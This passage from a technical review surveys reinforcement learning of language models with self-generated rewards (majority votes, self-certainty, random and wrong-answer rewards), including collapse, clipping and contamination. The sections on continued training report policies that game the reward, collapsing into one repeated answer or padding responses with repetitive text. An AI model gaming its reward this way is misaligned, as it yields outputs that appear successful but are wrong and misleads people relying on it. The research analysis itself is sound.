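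Taking more votes reduces only errors due to chance. If a policy gives the right answer 60 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the wrong answer wins 17 percent of eight-response votes but only about 4 percent of 64-response votes. If the policy instead gives the wrong answer 60 percent of the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to chance from those due to the policy's bias, and concludes that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Its method therefore deals only with errors due to chance.

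Majority voting can produce many correct rewards even when it picks a wrong answer, provided the wrong answers are scattered. When Zuo and colleagues started training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37 percent of the questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. When the most common answer was wrong, most of the other wrong responses didn't match it and so correctly got a reward of 0. But every reward of 1 on those questions reinforced a wrong response.

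### Large gains without answers

TTRL still raised scores substantially. The table shows percent accuracy on each benchmark before and after training on its questions. AMC is a mathematics competition similar to AIME.

| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
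| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

When trained on its own votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 almost as much as when trained on the real answers to the same questions. The gains on GPQA's science questions were much smaller, perhaps because those questions depend more on facts that a model can't learn from its own votes.

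Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately cannot explain all of this. If the model only converged on its first majority answer to each question, its final accuracy could not exceed the accuracy of those first answers. In a run on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B exceeded that limit by more than 20 points, so training on some questions must have changed the majority answer on others.

The habit of finishing an answer could carry over between questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 percent of the easiest MATH-500 questions, compared with 36.3 percent of those of medium difficulty. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After TTRL they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2 percent. The model probably knew how to solve many of these questions but kept writing until it reached the limit. On the hardest questions, where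 finishing is not enough, accuracy rose less, from 22.3 to 39.2 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested Intuitor more conventionally, training on 7,500 MATH problems and testing on different questions. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a program's output.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
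|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked slightly worse than rewarding correct answers in mathematics but better in programming, although the training data contained no programming problems. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response, including the reasoning, and not just the final answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K's grade-school problems. Much of that gain must have come from learning to give a coherent answer, since rewarding confidence can't have taught the model arithmetic from nothing, and the researchers report that it produced repetitive text and gibberish before training.

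### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained with the majority-vote reward for longer and on larger training sets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an algorithm closely related to GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

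The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. At first the policy improved as fast as one trained on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the other policy's final accuracy, and then collapsed as its reward rose sharply. The researchers read its responses and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

A model that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, because its responses all match the majority, whether they are right or wrong. Solving every problem would earn just as much but is much harder to learn. The collapse into a single answer also occurred on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

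He et al. compared five self-generated rewards on DAPO with a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. All five improved the policy at first but eventually made it worse. It declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. For example, 100 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5 get a reward of −0.5, but adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 raises it to −0.13.

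The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the drift penalty and the number of responses. These changes mostly affected when the collapse happened. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. That makes a simple engineering fix unlikely, although they did the longest runs on only one small model.

Training on a small set of questions avoids this collapse. In runs of 600 steps, policies trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, a policy soon gives the same answer to each question in every sample, so all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. This would explain why TTRL was stable on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. On a large set, the policy keeps earning rewards for more consistent answers to new questions, and it eventually learns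 a single answer that earns the reward on every question.

Training can be stable even when the votes are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the first majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on them still raised the policy's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC, even though its confidence in the wrong answers to those problems increased.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid collapse on large sets. The first was to stop early, using correct answers for 1 percent of the data to detect when accuracy peaked. The second was to take the votes once from the original model and keep those labels fixed, so that the policy couldn't change them during training. The third was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model's responses agreed most. This last method remained stable for three passes through the data and reached about the same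 accuracy as training on all of DAPO with correct answers. But it works by avoiding hard problems, which a policy would most need to learn from.

### Rewarding random and wrong answers

If these rewards mostly bring out existing abilities, a reward with no information about correctness might also work. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same questions but with different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500.

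| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer chosen as the label | +24.1 |
| A random half of all responses | +21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed final answer | +13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the questions where the model's majority answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that matched that answer. They suggest this worked because many wrong labels were close to the right answer, and because a response needed a readable final answer to earn the reward. Neither explanation applies to the random reward, which did not depend on the response.

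The results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong-answer rewards, and OLMo improved significantly only with correct answers. When Shao and colleagues repeated TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. Zuo and colleagues reported gains for Llama and Mistral models, so TTRL can work outside the Qwen family. Still, if a method has been tested only on Qwen models, its success may be due to the model.

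### Why random rewards worked

One explanation is that training amplified a useful habit the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0 percent of its responses to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and made up the output. These responses were right 60.9 percent of the time, and the others 28.0 percent. (A table in the paper gives 35.0 for the others, but only 28.0 fits the model's overall accuracy.) With most rewards, the share of responses containing code reached about 90 percent within 15 steps. With the random reward, the share took longer to rise but eventually reached 95.6 percent.

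The researchers then changed the habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. Rewarding every response that contained "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models. But in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a checker that passed anything containing "python" destroyed the policy's ability. The effect of such a reward therefore depends on how good the policy's code is.

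The habit of writing Python doesn't explain all the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses with boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain disappeared. But when they added the same condition to the wrong-answer reward, it still raised the MATH-500 score just as much, though it helped less on harder benchmarks. Other habits must have contributed, and the paper mentions less repetition as one candidate.

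Amplification explains why more code helped this model, but not why random rewards produced more code. On average, a random reward pushes every response up and down equally, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only random drift when Youden's index is 0. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in code to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one batch of responses can change the policy. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, often 20 percent, clipping cancels further pushes in the same direction.

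Suppose chance raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.40. This is an increase of a third, so clipping cancels upward pushes but leaves downward ones, and on average the probability falls back. A probability that starts at 0.90 can't rise by more than about 11 percent, so clipping never cancels its upward pushes. But if it falls by more than 20 percent, to below 0.72, clipping cancels the downward pushes and leaves the upward ones. On average, clipping therefore favours tokens that already have a high probability under the policy, such as those that begin a piece of code.

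When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance within 650 steps. Some runs without clipping still improved by chance, so one successful run with random rewards proves little. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that, with random rewards, clipping mainly changes the policy's entropy and does not extract useful information from the rewards.

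Another possible explanation is contamination: the model saw the test questions during pretraining, and later training helps it recall the answers. Shao and colleagues have some evidence for this. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct-answer rewards had a clear advantage. Recall could explain this difference, but the 2025 questions could also suit the model's habits less well.

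The model stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had not merely memorized final answers. It stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories, which suggests that it had learned to associate code with a familiar kind of question.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) makes the strongest claim for memorization and identifies layers that it says switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had improved at reasoning would show the same pattern, so this criterion assumes much of what the paper needs to establish. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. That makes leaked training questions an unlikely cause of its results, but the argument relies on the published list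 of that model's sources and doesn't rule out leaked test questions.

The first version of *Spurious Rewards* did not settle why random rewards produced gains. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute those gains to clipping and say they do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. This is compatible with the explanation based on the model's existing habits, because clipping explains why the policy changes and those habits explain why the change helps. It is still unclear how much of the gain on older benchmarks comes from memorized questions.

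### Training on a single example

Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with only one correct answer. Shao and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem raised its MATH-500 score by 26.0 points, close to the 29.1 from a full training set. Shafayat and colleagues describe the result as equal to training on about 1,200 problems. One answer can't contain the methods needed to solve hundreds of unrelated problems, so the model must already have been able to use most of them. Like the other weak rewards, single-example training often failed on models outside the Qwen family.

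Training on a single example can improve reasoning even without a correct answer to that example. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with an entropy reward in six separate runs, each on a single problem. In each run, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, yet the policy learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed. Those two were favourable choices, since the policy had also learned to solve them when trained on them directly, but the result shows that improvement on one question need not come from rewarding correct answers to another.

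### Self-play with a code executor

Some systems also do without human-written questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents programming problems of suitable difficulty and learns by solving them. According to He and colleagues, the system creates reference solutions by executing code and uses tests to decide the reward, so the reward is not self-generated even though people supply no answers.

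Suppose the model writes a short program and an input, then has to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct output even if all the model's predictions are wrong. This makes the check exact, and an answer the model repeats every time is still marked wrong whenever it is incorrect. But the check covers only what the program does, not whether the problem was worth solving or whether the skill will help with anything else.

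R-Zero, another self-play system that He and colleagues describe, lacks this protection. One model writes questions and another answers them, but a majority vote determines the reward for the answers. The first model is rewarded most when the second is about 50 percent confident, so training pushes it toward questions on which the vote is least certain.

Voting can also be combined with an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes from round to round under TTRL, and how checking responses with a tool can correct this. The method works only for questions that a tool can help check, so it extends exact checking to questions without answer keys but not to essays or research plans.

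### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Training elicits an ability when it makes a policy more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. It teaches an ability when the policy learns to solve problems it could not solve before, however many times it tried. A higher benchmark score doesn't distinguish the two, because benchmarks usually measure how often a policy succeeds, and both kinds of training raise that rate.

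One test is to sample the original policy many times. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A policy that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If a trained policy solves only problems that the original sometimes solved, training probably elicited an ability the original already had. This test is useless on multiple-choice questions, because guessing will eventually find the right option.

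The test can also make eliciting look like teaching when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the policy gets each one right half of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts, so 256 attempts would usually produce no correct solution. If training makes every step 95 percent reliable, the policy will solve the problem 60 percent of the time, even though it has learned no new step. This may be how TTRL policies exceeded the accuracy of their own first votes.

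A better comparison is with a control model trained on the same questions with a random or format reward. On MATH-500, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1, so correct answers were needed for at most 7.7 points of the gain. Changing the prompt is an even simpler control, because it leaves the weights unchanged. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. Without such controls, researchers can't tell how much of a gain came from their reward.

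How long a model can train on its own answers before the rewards become unreliable also gives some indication of its existing abilities. A study by He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and recorded when fewer than 1 percent of the rewards were accurate, which took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The paper presents this as a way to choose a model that takes little compute and needs no correct answers, although measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires them. The study covers only seven models, but it suggests that even RLVR depends heavily on abilities from pretraining.

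The clearest test of whether a reward can teach a model something new would use material the model cannot have seen. A researcher could invent an arithmetic operation and ask for its value on many pairs of numbers without giving the rule. At first, the model could only guess. A majority vote would reinforce its most common guess, and a confidence reward would make it more confident in that guess, but neither reward depends on the rule. An exact check would reward only correct answers, so a model that sometimes guessed correctly could gradually work out the rule.
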